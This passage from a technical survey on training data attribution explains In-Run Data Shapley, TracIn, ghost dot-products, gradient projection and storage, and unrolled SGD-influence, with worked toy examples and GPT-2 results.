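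The utility for the whole run is the sum of the utilities for the steps, so by linearity an example's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of its values at the steps that used it. By efficiency, the values within each batch add up to the drop in test loss at that step, so all the values together add up to the test loss at the start of training minus the test loss at the end. Linearity also means that an example's value for a whole validation set is the sum of its values for the set's members.

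If every step uses a single example, that example is the only player and gets credit for the whole drop in loss. Its In-Run Data Shapley value then equals the ideal score that Garima and colleagues started from. The Shapley value also extends that score to minibatches without approximating it, which they could not do.

The idea of summing over steps came from federated learning, where many data owners train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a coordinator selects some of the owners and combines their updates. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) computed the Shapley value of the selected owners in each round and added the values across rounds, using sampling to reduce the computation. A language model may train for hundreds of thousands of steps, and a batch of 16 examples has 65,536 possible groups, so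 In-Run Data Shapley needed a faster method. It approximates the utility so that the average over orders has a closed formula.

### The first-order score

Write g for the gradient of a training example at wₜ and g′ for the gradient of the test example. The one-step approximation turns the utility into a sum over the members of the group:

Uₜ(S) ≈ ηₜ Σ g′ · g, summed over the examples in S.

An example now adds the same amount, ηₜ g′ · g, whichever examples joined before it, so its average over all orders is also ηₜ g′ · g. This first-order value is the learning rate times the gradient similarity. Summing it over the steps that used the example gives the TracIn score.

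Wang and colleagues point out the match, although they call the gradient formula "TracIN-Ideal", a name that better suits the score based on actual loss drops. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) states the equivalence only for minibatches of one example, but it holds for any batch size b if the learning rate includes the factor 1/b.

This gives TracIn a new but fairly weak theoretical justification. When examples don't interact, almost any sensible rule credits each one with what it adds, so the leave-one-out effect within the step and the Banzhaf value would both give the same number. The choice of the Shapley value matters only when one example's contribution depends on the others, and the approximation has to include curvature to capture that dependence.

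### Interactions within a batch

Let G(S) be the sum of the gradients in group S, and H the Hessian of the test loss at wₜ. Keeping the next term of the expansion gives

Uₜ(S) ≈ ηₜ g′ · G(S) − (ηₜ²/2) G(S) · H G(S).

Multiplying out the last term produces two kinds of pieces. Each example i in the group brings a piece of its own, (ηₜ²/2) gᵢ · H gᵢ. Each pair i and j brings ηₜ² gᵢ · H gⱼ, but only if both are in the group. In a random order, the pair's piece appears at the moment the second of the two joins, and falls on that example. Each is second in half of the orders, so each carries half of the piece. Collecting everything that falls on z gives the second-order score:

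φ(z) = ηₜ g′ · g − (ηₜ²/2) g · H (Σ gⱼ), with the sum over the whole batch, including z.

The first part is the gradient similarity term from before. The second is the interaction term, which is large and positive when the other examples push the parameters in a direction similar to z's, as measured by the curvature of the test loss. This lowers z's score.

Suppose a batch holds two copies of A at (0,0), with a learning rate of 0.1 and the gradients summed. Each copy has the gradient g = (−1,0), the test gradient is (−2,−2), and all four entries of H are 1. The first part of the score is 0.2 for each copy. The second part subtracts 0.1²/2 times g · H (g + g), which is 2, so it takes away 0.01 and each copy gets 0.19. The step moves the parameters to (0.2, 0) and lowers the test loss from 2 to ½ × 1.8² = 1.62. The true drop is 0.38, which equals the sum of the two scores.

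| | First-order | Second-order | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone in the batch | 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Each of two copies | 0.2 | 0.19 | – |
| Both copies together | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The second-order scores add up exactly to the total drop in loss because the loss in this model has no higher-order terms. Working by hand through the orders in which the copies can join gives the same score. The copy that joins first lowers the loss by 0.195 and the one that joins second lowers it by 0.185, which averages to 0.19.

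Interaction can also raise a score. If the batch contains A and B instead, B lowers the prediction, which leaves a larger error for A to correct. A's contribution is 0.195 if it is added first and 0.205 if it is added second, so its second-order score is the average, 0.2, slightly more than the 0.195 it would score alone. B's second-order score is −0.2.

Wang and colleagues write that if the training set contains many copies of an example, the interaction term effectively spreads the value among them. In the toy batch, a second copy lowers the first one's credit only from 0.195 to 0.19, so together the copies get almost twice the credit of a single copy. Most of the sharing happens across steps. If both copies are in every batch until the parameters settle, each gets 0.75 in total, half of the 1.5 that a single copy would get by itself. This is because the model fits A in fewer steps with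 two copies, and after that neither copy has much gradient left. The first-order scores capture this almost as well, at 0.778 per copy. The interaction term matters more when steps are long or when a batch contains many near-copies.

### Accuracy on GPT-2

The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 adds checks that the first version lacked. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at step 3,500 of its training on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The batch had 16 examples and the learning rate was 0.0003. To get reference values, they averaged each example's marginal contributions over 1,000 random orders of the batch, using actual changes in loss. The first-order scores had a root mean squared error of only about 0.0003 against these values.

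That number is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores were, so the rank correlations from further tests are more informative. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the Spearman correlation between the closed-form and sampled scores, which compares only their order, was 0.99. At 0.005, far above the normal rate for pretraining a language model, it fell to 0.79. The error also grew with the learning rate, but unevenly. It was about four times as large at 0.0006 as at 0.0003, which is consistent with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate, but raising the rate another eightfold increased the error only from 0.0012 to 0.0017.

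Wang and colleagues also checked the utility itself by comparing the predicted change in loss from a single step with the actual change. The first-order approximation gave a Spearman correlation above 0.94, and adding the curvature term did not notably improve it. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the curvature term cut the error from under 10% to under 4%, because a better estimate of the size of each change need not alter how the changes rank.

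For most purposes, then, the first-order score looks sufficient. It also takes less computation, since the second-order score requires an extra backward pass through the network at every step. One result favours the second-order score. Wang and colleagues took validation texts from each of 16 parts of the Pile, such as legal opinions or programming questions, and counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring training texts came from the same part. The count was higher with the second-order score in 14 of the 16 cases. Some of the gains were large. For books from Project Gutenberg, the result relative to the books' share of the Pile rose from 8.7 to 15.3. The interaction term can therefore affect which texts rank highest, even if it barely improves the loss prediction.

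All of these accuracy checks cover single steps of plain SGD, but the GPT-2 runs used AdamW. The scores therefore describe steps that training did not take, and they would not add up to the real fall in loss even if the expansion were perfect. Wang and colleagues defend SGD as a workable substitute, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) develops a version for Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models.

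### How far the fairness claim holds

Wang and colleagues present In-Run Data Shapley as a fair way to attribute contributions because it satisfies the Shapley axioms. It satisfies them for an approximate utility, since its closed formulas compute that utility's Shapley value exactly. Two copies of A in one batch therefore always get equal scores. Sampling methods estimate the Shapley value of the true utility, and their random errors can give identical examples different scores. However, the first-order In-Run scores add up to the approximate drop of 0.4, not the true drop of 0.38.

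That discrepancy is small. A more serious question is how to interpret a group's utility summed over a run. Every step starts from the parameters that the real run reached with all the data. A model trained only on the group would soon have had different parameters, and the calculation doesn't use such a model. Yet Wang and colleagues interpret the sum as the total change in loss if training had used only that group.

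The two quantities can differ widely, as the two copies of A show. With both copies in every batch, the utility of the group containing just one copy, summed over the run, is 0.764, whereas actually training on one copy lowers the test loss by 1.5. The summed utility is lower because at each step the single copy starts from parameters that both copies have already improved, which leaves less to gain. In this example, both methods give each copy a final value of 0.75, but only because the copies are symmetric in both games.

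The agreement disappears when the copies are in different batches. In the earlier run that alternated between them, the copy used first scored about 0.80 and the other about 0.70, while retraining-based Data Shapley still gives each 0.75. This violates no axiom, because the symmetry axiom only covers players who add the same amount to every group, and the two copies contributed at different points in training. Data owners might still object, because the average value of a text in the GPT-2 experiments shrank towards zero over the first 10,000 steps, so what an author was paid would depend partly on where the shuffle had placed the text.

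Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, had raised this objection against the federated version. Two owners with identical data can receive very different credit if the coordinator selects one of them more often, because an owner gets zero for any round they sit out. The researchers therefore estimate what each owner would have contributed in the rounds they missed. They use a table of the value of every group of owners in every round, which training fills in only partly, and prove that under mild conditions the table is regular enough to estimate the missing entries from the known ones. TracInCP does something similar but cruder by scoring every training example at every checkpoint.

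Wang, Rausch and colleagues had seen the dependence on order as an advantage. Updates usually get smaller as training goes on, so data used late influences the model less. The score should reflect this when the aim is to explain how one particular model developed, but it is a poor reason to pay one owner less than another for the same data, because neither controlled the shuffle.

Wang and colleagues give a similar reply in the ICLR version. They acknowledge that the outcome of one run depends on the order of the data, whereas the Shapley value requires a utility that depends only on which players are in the group. They also acknowledge that extending the axioms to sequences is not straightforward. Earlier work avoided the problem by averaging over all possible runs. Wang and colleagues argue that the right target depends on the application. Someone diagnosing a model or interpreting its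 decisions needs scores for that model, while someone assessing data quality needs a measure of the data's general effect on the learning algorithm, independent of the seed. *f-INE* likewise concludes that In-Run Data Shapley remains highly relevant for anyone interested in one specific run.

The reply is convincing for diagnosis. By the same reasoning, though, one of the paper's main applications needs the other kind of score, because it uses In-Run Data Shapley to judge the quality of the Pile and filter out bad text. The filtered data made training faster, which suggests that scores from one run can be a useful proxy for quality even if they are not the right quantity in principle. Wang and colleagues still see a use for retraining-based Data Shapley, because it works with any learning algorithm, including those that don't learn in steps, and doesn't require access to the training code.

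Like any sum of one-step effects, the score also gives an example no credit for making later examples more useful. Zeng, Tian and colleagues make this criticism of existing Shapley methods for federated learning in *Ripple Shapley*.

### Using the method

As with the ideal score, developers must choose their test examples before training starts. Wang and colleagues note that this is often possible, for example with public benchmarks, in machine learning competitions, or where regulations specify the validation data. But it prevents developers from using the method to explain unexpected behavior in a finished model, which is one of the most common reasons for wanting influence scores. For that case, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them, as TracInCP does. Developers must then decide, once again, which checkpoints to use.

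The paper's formulas have a minus sign that gives helpful examples negative scores. Its experiments use the opposite convention and remove texts with negative scores as harmful. Anyone who copies the published formulas and then deletes every example with a negative score would throw away the most useful data.

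## Computing gradient similarities at an affordable cost

TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley both need a separate gradient for each training example, which ordinary training doesn't produce. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients by working backwards through the network from the loss, returns only the sum of these gradients over the batch, because the parameter update uses only the sum.

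Running backpropagation on one example at a time gives each example's gradient, but it is slow because GPUs get their speed from processing many examples at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that it makes training at least b times slower for a batch of b examples. Storing the gradients also takes a lot of memory. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so one gradient takes about half a gigabyte at 32-bit precision, and the gradients for a batch of 16 take about 8 gigabytes.

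However, the scores only require dot products of gradients, and a program can get those without forming the gradients.

### The ghost dot-product

Most of the parameters in a language model are in linear layers. Each one multiplies a list of inputs h by a grid of weights to get a list of outputs. Let e be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to those outputs. If the weight between input j and output k increases slightly, output k rises by hⱼ times the increase, and the loss changes by eₖ times that. The gradient for this weight is therefore hⱼeₖ. For a second example, with inputs h′ and output gradients e′, it is h′ⱼe′ₖ. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up gives

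Σⱼ Σₖ hⱼeₖ h′ⱼe′ₖ = (Σⱼ hⱼh′ⱼ) × (Σₖ eₖe′ₖ) = (h · h′) × (e · e′).

This is the last-layer formula from earlier, and it holds for every linear layer. Adding the results for all layers gives the gradient similarity.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first example has inputs (1,2) and output gradients (3,−1), and the second has inputs (2,1) and output gradients (1,1). The inner products are 4 for the inputs and 2 for the output gradients, so the gradient similarity is 4 × 2 = 8. Computing the full gradients first gives the same answer. The first example's gradient is a matrix with rows (3,−1) and (6,−2), the second's has rows (2,2) and (1,1), and their entry-by-entry products sum to 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. Ordinary backpropagation would return only the sum of the two matrices, with rows (5,1) and (7,−1), which isn't enough to recover the similarity.

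Backpropagation already provides h and e separately for each example, because it combines examples only when it computes the weight gradients. Wang and colleagues adapted their method, the ghost dot-product, from Lee and Kifer's "ghost clipping", which protects the privacy of training data by limiting how much any one example can change the model. To do this, ghost clipping needs the length of each example's gradient, which is the square root of the gradient's dot product with itself. Similar formulas exist for other types of layer, including convolutions and word embeddings.

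### Sequences of text

A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the gradient of a layer is the sum of T grids, one per position. The dot product of two such sums has a term for every pair of positions:

gradient similarity = Σ (hᵢ · h′ⱼ) × (eᵢ · e′ⱼ), summed over positions i in one text and j in the other.

The program computes two T by T tables, one of inner products between inputs and one of inner products between output gradients, then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The tables hold 2T² numbers, so Wang and colleagues recommend this method when 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. Otherwise, it takes less memory to build each example's gradient for that layer and compute the dot product directly.

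A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the size of the large layers in the small GPT-2, has 2,359,296 weights. At T = 1,024, the maximum text length in the GPT-2 experiments, the tables hold 2,097,152 numbers, about 11% fewer than the layer's weights. This is still more than the 589,824 weights in a 768-by-768 layer, so the tables save no space there. At T = 2,048, the tables hold 8,388,608 numbers, more than three times the number of weights in the larger layer. In every case, a single backward pass supplies all the inputs and output gradients.

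The rule covers memory but not computing time. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate operation counts for both routes. For one test example and 16 training examples at T = 1,024, the tables need about 64 billion operations in this layer, while building the gradients needs about 41 billion. The tables therefore save a little memory but take longer. At T = 512, they need less memory and fewer operations, about 16 billion against 21 billion. Liu and colleagues' software estimates the resources both routes need for every layer and uses the route that needs less.

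### One backward pass or two

The test example also needs a gradient at every step. Wang and colleagues add its loss to the losses of the training batch and run one backward pass on the total. Each example's outputs affect only its own loss, so the output gradients stay separate.

The test example must not affect the parameter update, or the model would be training on it. The program therefore computes the update using only the training examples' saved inputs and output gradients, which doesn't require another backward pass.

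The second-order score also needs g · HG for each training example, where g is that example's gradient, G is the sum of the gradients in the batch and H is the Hessian of the test loss. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is far too many to store. A standard method computes HG without forming H, by differentiating the dot product of the test example's gradient and G with respect to the parameters while treating G as a constant.

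For example, in the batch with two copies of A, G = (−2, 0), and the test example's gradient at parameters (w₁, w₂) is w₁ + w₂ − 2 in both entries. The dot product of G and the test gradient is −2(w₁ + w₂ − 2). Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both −2, so HG = (−2, −2). The dot product of HG with A's gradient (−1, 0) is 2, as before.

Differentiating the dot product takes a second backward pass, which can't start until the first has produced G. One extra pass is enough for the whole batch because G is the same for every example. In a deep network, a layer's output gradients also depend on the weights of the layers above it, which adds further terms. Wang and colleagues show how to compute these terms from inner products too, so the method never forms a full gradient for any example.

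### Speed on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues measured how many training examples per second the small GPT-2 could process on one 80 GB A100 GPU. The direct versions compute each example's gradient separately.

| | Examples per second | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 1 |
| First-order scores, ghost | 70.5 | 1.08 |
| Second-order scores, ghost | 34.4 | 2.2 |
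| First-order scores, direct | 4.2 | 18 |
| Second-order scores, direct | 1.8 | 42 |

At these speeds, a four-day training run would take about eight hours longer with first-order scores and almost five days longer with second-order scores. With the direct first-order version, the run would take more than ten weeks in total.

According to the paper's text, the ghost versions are more than 30 times faster than the direct ones, but its table shows speedups of about 17 times for first-order scores and 19 times for second-order scores. The 30-times claim also appears in the first version of the paper, which had a chart of runtimes instead of the table, so it may be based on older measurements. The first-order ghost version is still close to the speed of ordinary training, so the discrepancy doesn't change the practical conclusion.

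That low overhead depends on having few test examples. With a batch of 16, as in the other GPT-2 experiments, one test example adds about 6% to the work, which would explain most of the 8% slowdown. Sixteen test examples would roughly double the work. The batch must also fit in GPU memory along with the saved inputs and output gradients. If it doesn't, the program can process it in smaller parts, which requires extra backward passes. These figures are for SGD-style scores. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* reports about 95% of normal throughput for a ghost approximation designed for Adam.

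### Random projection

The ghost dot-product doesn't save gradients for later use. To explain a prediction later, a developer must recompute the training gradients at saved checkpoints or have stored them. Storing full gradients from the small GPT-2 for 233,000 texts would take over 100 terabytes. Storing h and e instead saves space only for short texts. For the 768 by 3,072 layer, T must be below about 614.

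Random projection is the most common way to compress gradients. In its simplest form, the program draws a random list of plus and minus signs, one for each parameter. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching sign and adds up the results to get one number. Repeating this with k different lists gives k numbers. All examples must use the same k lists.

Dot products survive this because the unwanted terms cancel on average. If r is one of the random lists, then

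(r · g) × (r · g′) = Σ rᵢ² gᵢg′ᵢ + Σ rᵢrⱼ gᵢg′ⱼ, where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j.

Every rᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is g · g′. Each rᵢrⱼ in the second sum is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so that sum averages to zero. In the two-by-two layer, the flattened gradients are (3, −1, 6, −2) and (2, 2, 1, 1). With signs (+, +, +, +) the estimate is 6 × 6 = 36, and with signs (+, +, −, +) it is −6 × 4 = −24. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over all 16 possible lists of signs is exactly 8, the true dot product.

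Averaging k random lists reduces the typical error to about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths, or about 0.01 in cosine similarity when k = 8,192. Examples strongly related to the test example therefore keep their high scores, but the order of examples whose gradients are almost perpendicular to the test gradient becomes unreliable. This fits Schioppa's finding that projections of this size closely reproduced the full similarities.

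The usual theoretical justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projecting n vectors to k dimensions roughly preserves the distances between them, with k growing only with the logarithm of n. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraSS* that this doesn't fully justify using projected gradients in influence functions, which put an inverse Hessian between the two gradients. TracIn avoids this problem because it uses plain dot products.

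### Making projection cheap

The projection itself can take a lot of memory and computation. Compressing a full GPT-2 gradient to 8,192 numbers this way requires a table of about a trillion random signs, or four terabytes if each sign is stored in 32 bits. Programs can avoid storing the table by generating the signs as needed or by using structured random matrices, but they still have to process every entry of every gradient.

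For linear layers, it is better to project h and e separately and then combine them. If two random matrices shorten the lists to 64 numbers each, the compressed gradient of the 768 by 3,072 layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two matrices together have fewer than 250,000 entries, while a single matrix compressing the whole gradient to the same size would have 9.7 billion. The program also never has to build the full gradient. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, credit this two-sided projection to the original TracIn paper.

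LoGra uses the same idea to apply two-sided projection to larger models. *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, 2025) reports up to 6,500 times the throughput of more compute-intensive methods, and a fifth of their GPU memory use, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion-token dataset.

Hu and colleagues reduce the computation further by exploiting the many zeros in single-example gradients. Their sparse projection adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to one of the k output numbers, so it can skip zeros, and a larger k takes no extra work. To save more time, their GraSS method first discards most of the gradient's entries at random. FactGraSS, a variant for linear layers, discards entries of h and e instead, so it also avoids building the full gradient.

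Hu and colleagues tested the compressed gradients by how well the resulting influence scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. On GPT-2, with 4,096 numbers per layer, FactGraSS did about as well as LoGra (a correlation of 0.236 against 0.234), and compression took 6.3 seconds instead of 22.2. Keeping a random selection of entries, without projection, scored 0.239. On a model that generates music, however, random selection reached only 0.147, while a conventional fast projection to the same size reached 0.401. GraSS reached 0.341 and was about 100 times faster than the conventional projection. Random selection is therefore too risky as a default, and Hu and colleagues say the reasons it works remain largely unexplored.

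Faster projection also helps less when other steps take most of the time. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, FactGraSS compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but computing, compressing and saving them together was only about 18% faster. At that speed, processing a billion tokens takes about 32 hours on one H200 GPU.

### Fewer parameters

Another option is to compute gradients for fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and adds an adapter, the product of two thin trainable matrices, to each layer. With rank 8, the adapter for a 768 by 3,072 layer has 8 × (768 + 3,072) = 30,720 parameters, 77 times fewer than the layer itself. Quirke and colleagues recommend training an adapter and scoring only its gradients when the developer controls the training.

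If fine-tuning changed only the adapter, computing gradients for the adapter alone loses nothing, because the frozen weights contributed nothing to the change in loss. If the original training updated all the weights, an adapter added afterwards gives scores based on parameters that were not part of that training. These scores may still be useful, but the derivation of TracIn no longer justifies them.

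Last-layer gradients take even less computation. In an ordinary classifier, the forward pass produces the last layer's inputs h and the predicted probabilities, and e can be computed from those probabilities and the correct label, so the scores don't require a backward pass. The objections to relying on the last layer still apply. The savings are also smaller for language models, because e has an entry for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text, which for GPT-2 means 50,257 entries per position.

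### Storing gradients for later questions

Even projected gradients take up a lot of space. *LoRIF* reports 575 gibibytes (GiB) for the 233,000 texts mentioned above, at a compression level that kept the scores fairly accurate. Loading the gradients from disk took up 96% of the 211 seconds needed to answer a batch of queries.

The paper approximates each layer's projected gradient by the product of two short lists, u and v. This works because a few directions often account for most of a gradient. A 64 by 64 grid then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The dot product of two grids approximated this way is (u · u′) × (v · v′), the same shortcut the ghost dot-product uses.

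On OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced storage for a fine-tuning dataset from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds. To check quality, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. It rose by 0.50 percentage points with the compressed store and 0.55 with the original one. Using some of the saved space for a less severe projection increased the rise to 0.99 points, with a store of 647 GiB. These scores include an inverse Hessian, but the storage method also works for plain dot products.

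Another approach is to store no training gradients and recompute them for each batch of queries. On GPT-2, the influence-function method EK-FAC did this and predicted retraining results better than any of the stored-gradient methods, but it took 20 hours, while they took minutes or seconds. Storing gradients saves computation only if there are enough later queries, because it requires its own pass over the training data. For a single known set of test examples, it is simpler to compute each training gradient, score it and discard it.

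### Software

Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, includes TracIn and can collect the inputs and output gradients from an existing PyTorch training loop without changing it. At each step, it can also compare every example in the current batch with a chosen set of test examples, as first-order In-Run Data Shapley requires. In the developers' tests, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 GPUs.

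Bergson, a library from the research group EleutherAI, can either store gradients for later queries or score the training data against preset queries without storing them. It is free to use under the MIT licence, and PyPI's *Bergson* page lists support for models with more than 70 billion parameters spread over several machines. The command that builds a gradient store works on one checkpoint at a time, so for TracInCP the user must run it for each checkpoint and add up the scores, weighted by learning rate.

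Two older libraries have a narrower focus. LogIX, which Choe introduced with LoGra, stores projected gradients, while Kronfluence specialises in influence functions. Liu and colleagues compare all four libraries on a list of features they chose themselves, and find that only their own library has every one. Bergson is a good starting point for running many queries on a finished model, while dattri-LLM is better suited to scoring during training.

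### Comparing the costs

Which method needs the least computation depends on how often training repeats the data. Scoring at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. The CIFAR-10 experiment used one checkpoint for every 30 epochs, so scoring added little. But large language models are often trained on most of their data only once. Scoring at five checkpoints would then take about five times as much computation as training, whereas first-order in-run scoring with a single test example adds less than a tenth of the training computation. For such models, in-run scoring is the obvious choice if the developers know in advance what they want to measure. If they don't, a store built from one or two checkpoints is more realistic than a full TracInCP calculation.

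| | Checkpoint scoring | In-run scoring | Stored gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra passes | One over the training data per checkpoint, repeated for each new set of test examples | First-order: only the test examples, at every step. Second-order: also one more backward pass per step | One over the training data per checkpoint, then only the new test examples |
| GPU memory | The model, the test gradients and one batch | Ordinary training, plus saved inputs and output gradients for the batch | The model, one batch and the projection matrices |
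| Disk | The checkpoints | The scores | The checkpoints and a compressed gradient for every training example at each one |
| Can developers choose test examples afterwards? | Yes, but each new set costs as much as the first | No | Yes, at little extra cost |

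## Following an example's effect through the rest of training

TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley add up an example's effects at single steps without accounting for what happens to those effects afterward. Every later step starts from parameters that the example helped to produce, so later training can erase or amplify what the model learned from it.

Erasure is easy to see in a run of 50 steps on A, starting from (0,0) with a learning rate of 0.1. TracIn credits A with 0.2 for the first step, more than for any later step. But without the first step, the other 49 would still have brought the parameters to almost the same place, and the final test loss would have been only 0.0006 higher.

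Showing amplification requires a slightly richer model. Suppose the prediction is u × v, the target is 1, and both parameters start at 0.1. The gradient for u is proportional to v and vice versa, so raising one makes the other grow faster. The first step raises both by about 0.01. Skipping it puts the run one step behind, and the gap in each parameter grows to about 0.038 before shrinking towards zero as u and v approach 1. The first step's effect therefore depends on when training stops. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predict that influence can peak, and even change sign, as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. They first confirmed this in a toy model.

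### Removing an example from one step

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) measures what an example's use at one step was worth by the end of training. Take the example out of that step, replay the rest of the run with the same minibatches in the same order, and compare the final test losses. With ŵ for the final parameters of the real run and ŵ′ for those of the altered run,

TSLOO of z on z′ = ℓ(ŵ′, z′) − ℓ(ŵ, z′).

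A positive value means that using z at that step helped. The idea comes from *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019), which removes an example from every step that used it and calls the resulting change in the parameters SGD-influence. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces the name TSLOO and removes the example from one step only. The two definitions agree if training uses each example only once, as it often does for large language models.

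Replaying the same run keeps the starting parameters and data order fixed, so TSLOO avoids the random variation that makes ordinary leave-one-out effects hard to measure. TSLOO can also give identical examples different scores if training used them at different times, whereas an influence function always gives them the same score.

Suppose training consists of two steps on A. The parameters move from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) and then to (0.19, 0), where the test loss is ½ × 1.81² = 1.63805. Without the first step, the remaining step would have ended at (0.1, 0), with a test loss of 1.805. The first step's TSLOO is the difference, 0.16695, compared with its TracIn credit of 0.2.

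### The unrolled approximation

Measuring TSLOO exactly means rerunning the rest of training for every example at every step. Unrolling estimates it from the original run by carrying the initial change forward through the later updates.

Leaving z out of step s removes its push on the parameters. Just after that step, the altered run therefore differs from the real one by

dₛ₊₁ = ηₛ ∇ℓ(wₛ, z).

Here ηₛ includes the division by the batch size. At each later step t, both runs use the same minibatch, but they compute its gradient at different parameters. If Lₜ is the sum of the minibatch's losses and Hₜ is its Hessian at wₜ, the gap becomes

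dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηₜ [∇Lₜ(wₜ + dₜ) − ∇Lₜ(wₜ)] ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) dₜ.

The matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, and the approximation holds because the Hessian gives the rate at which a gradient changes as the parameters move. Repeating this up to the last step, k, and taking the dot product with the final test gradient gives

TSLOO ≈ ηₛ ∇ℓ(ŵ, z′) · (I − ηₖHₖ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇ℓ(wₛ, z).

This Hessian describes the training loss of later minibatches, not the test loss as in the second-order In-Run score.

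In the run with two visits to A, the gradient at the first visit is (−1, 0). The Hessian of A's loss has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the second visit multiplies the first parameter's gap by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The final test gradient is (−1.81, −1.81). The estimate is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.81 = 0.1629.

The second visit to A shrinks the effect of the first because it partly makes up for the first visit when training skips it. Without the first visit, the model's error on A at the second visit is 1 instead of 0.9, so it takes a step of 0.1 instead of 0.09. The first visit's contribution therefore shrinks from 0.1 to 0.09 by the end. The size of the test gradient has also fallen from 2 to 1.81, because the prediction is closer to its target.

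| | First visit | Second visit | Both visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn credit | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.371 |
| Unrolled estimate | 0.1629 | 0.1629 | 0.3258 |
| True effect of removal | 0.16695 | 0.16695 | 0.36195 |

Removing either visit leaves one step on A, so the two visits have the same TSLOO, but TracIn again assigns more influence to the earlier one. The unrolled estimate for a single visit is slightly low only because it treats the test loss as linear. Its estimate of the parameter change is exact because A's loss has constant curvature.

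In general, a later step multiplies the gap in a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so at ordinary learning rates the gap shrinks if the curvature is positive and grows if it is negative. In the u × v model, the curvature in the direction that raises both parameters equally is about −0.97 at the start, so the gap grows by nearly 10% per step. Near the solution the curvature is 2, and each step removes a fifth of the gap. In a direction with no curvature, the gap doesn't change. For example, A's loss doesn't depend on the second parameter, so further steps on A would never erase B's effect on it.

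### Retracing the run with SGD-influence

The matrices in the product are far too large to build. Hara and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the test example:

1. During training, save the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the minibatch at every step.
2. After training, compute the test gradient at the final parameters and call it u.
3. Go to the last step. For each example in its minibatch, take the dot product of u with the example's gradient, multiply by the learning rate and add the result to the example's score.
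4. Replace u with u − ηHu, and repeat from step 3 for the preceding training step.

For the two visits to A, u starts as (−1.81, −1.81), which gives the second visit a score of 0.1629. It then becomes (−1.629, −1.81), which gives the first visit the same score. One backward pass through the training steps scores every training example for one test example, and computing the product Hu requires only one extra differentiation per step.

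The main obstacle is storage. Saving the small GPT-2 at each of 100,000 steps would take about 50 terabytes. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported that the largest exactly unrolled model they knew of had 300,000 parameters.

Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last epoch, which found harmful training images about as well as retracing all 20. But in their main experiment, they retrained normally for 19 epochs and left out the flagged images only in the last one, so the test could hardly reveal effects from earlier in training. Retracing only the last epoch is clearly unsuitable for studying what a model learned at the beginning.

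### Examples that come back

When an example is used several times in training, Hara and colleagues add up the estimated effects of removing each use. This sum is biased. In the toy run, it predicts that removing both uses would shift the first parameter by −0.18, but the true shift is −0.19. The difference arises because the effect of removing the first use is estimated with the second still in place, and the second partly offsets the removal.

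The error can become very large. After 50 visits, the sum predicts a shift of about −0.03, but removing all 50 would shift the parameter by −0.995. This case is extreme because A is the entire training set. In a large set, one example usually accounts for little of the total curvature, and the other examples still constrain the parameters after it is removed.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, correct the bias by tracking a version of the run that leaves the example out every time. Whenever a minibatch contains z, their method updates the gap as

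dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ + ηₜHᶻ) dₜ + ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z),

where Hᶻ is the Hessian of z's own loss. The added Hessian cancels z's part of Hₜ, since z would not be there to pull the parameters back. In the toy run the two cancel completely, and the method gives the correct shift of −0.19.

On small neural networks trained on 400 clean examples, the correction reduced the average error by 17%. But it requires a separate gap vector and Hessian calculation for every training example at every step, so with 400 examples it takes roughly 400 times as many Hessian calculations as SGD-influence. Shi and colleagues suggest applying the correction at random half the time, or only early in training, but they acknowledge that the extra computation still limits the method's use on large datasets.

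### Leaving out the curvature

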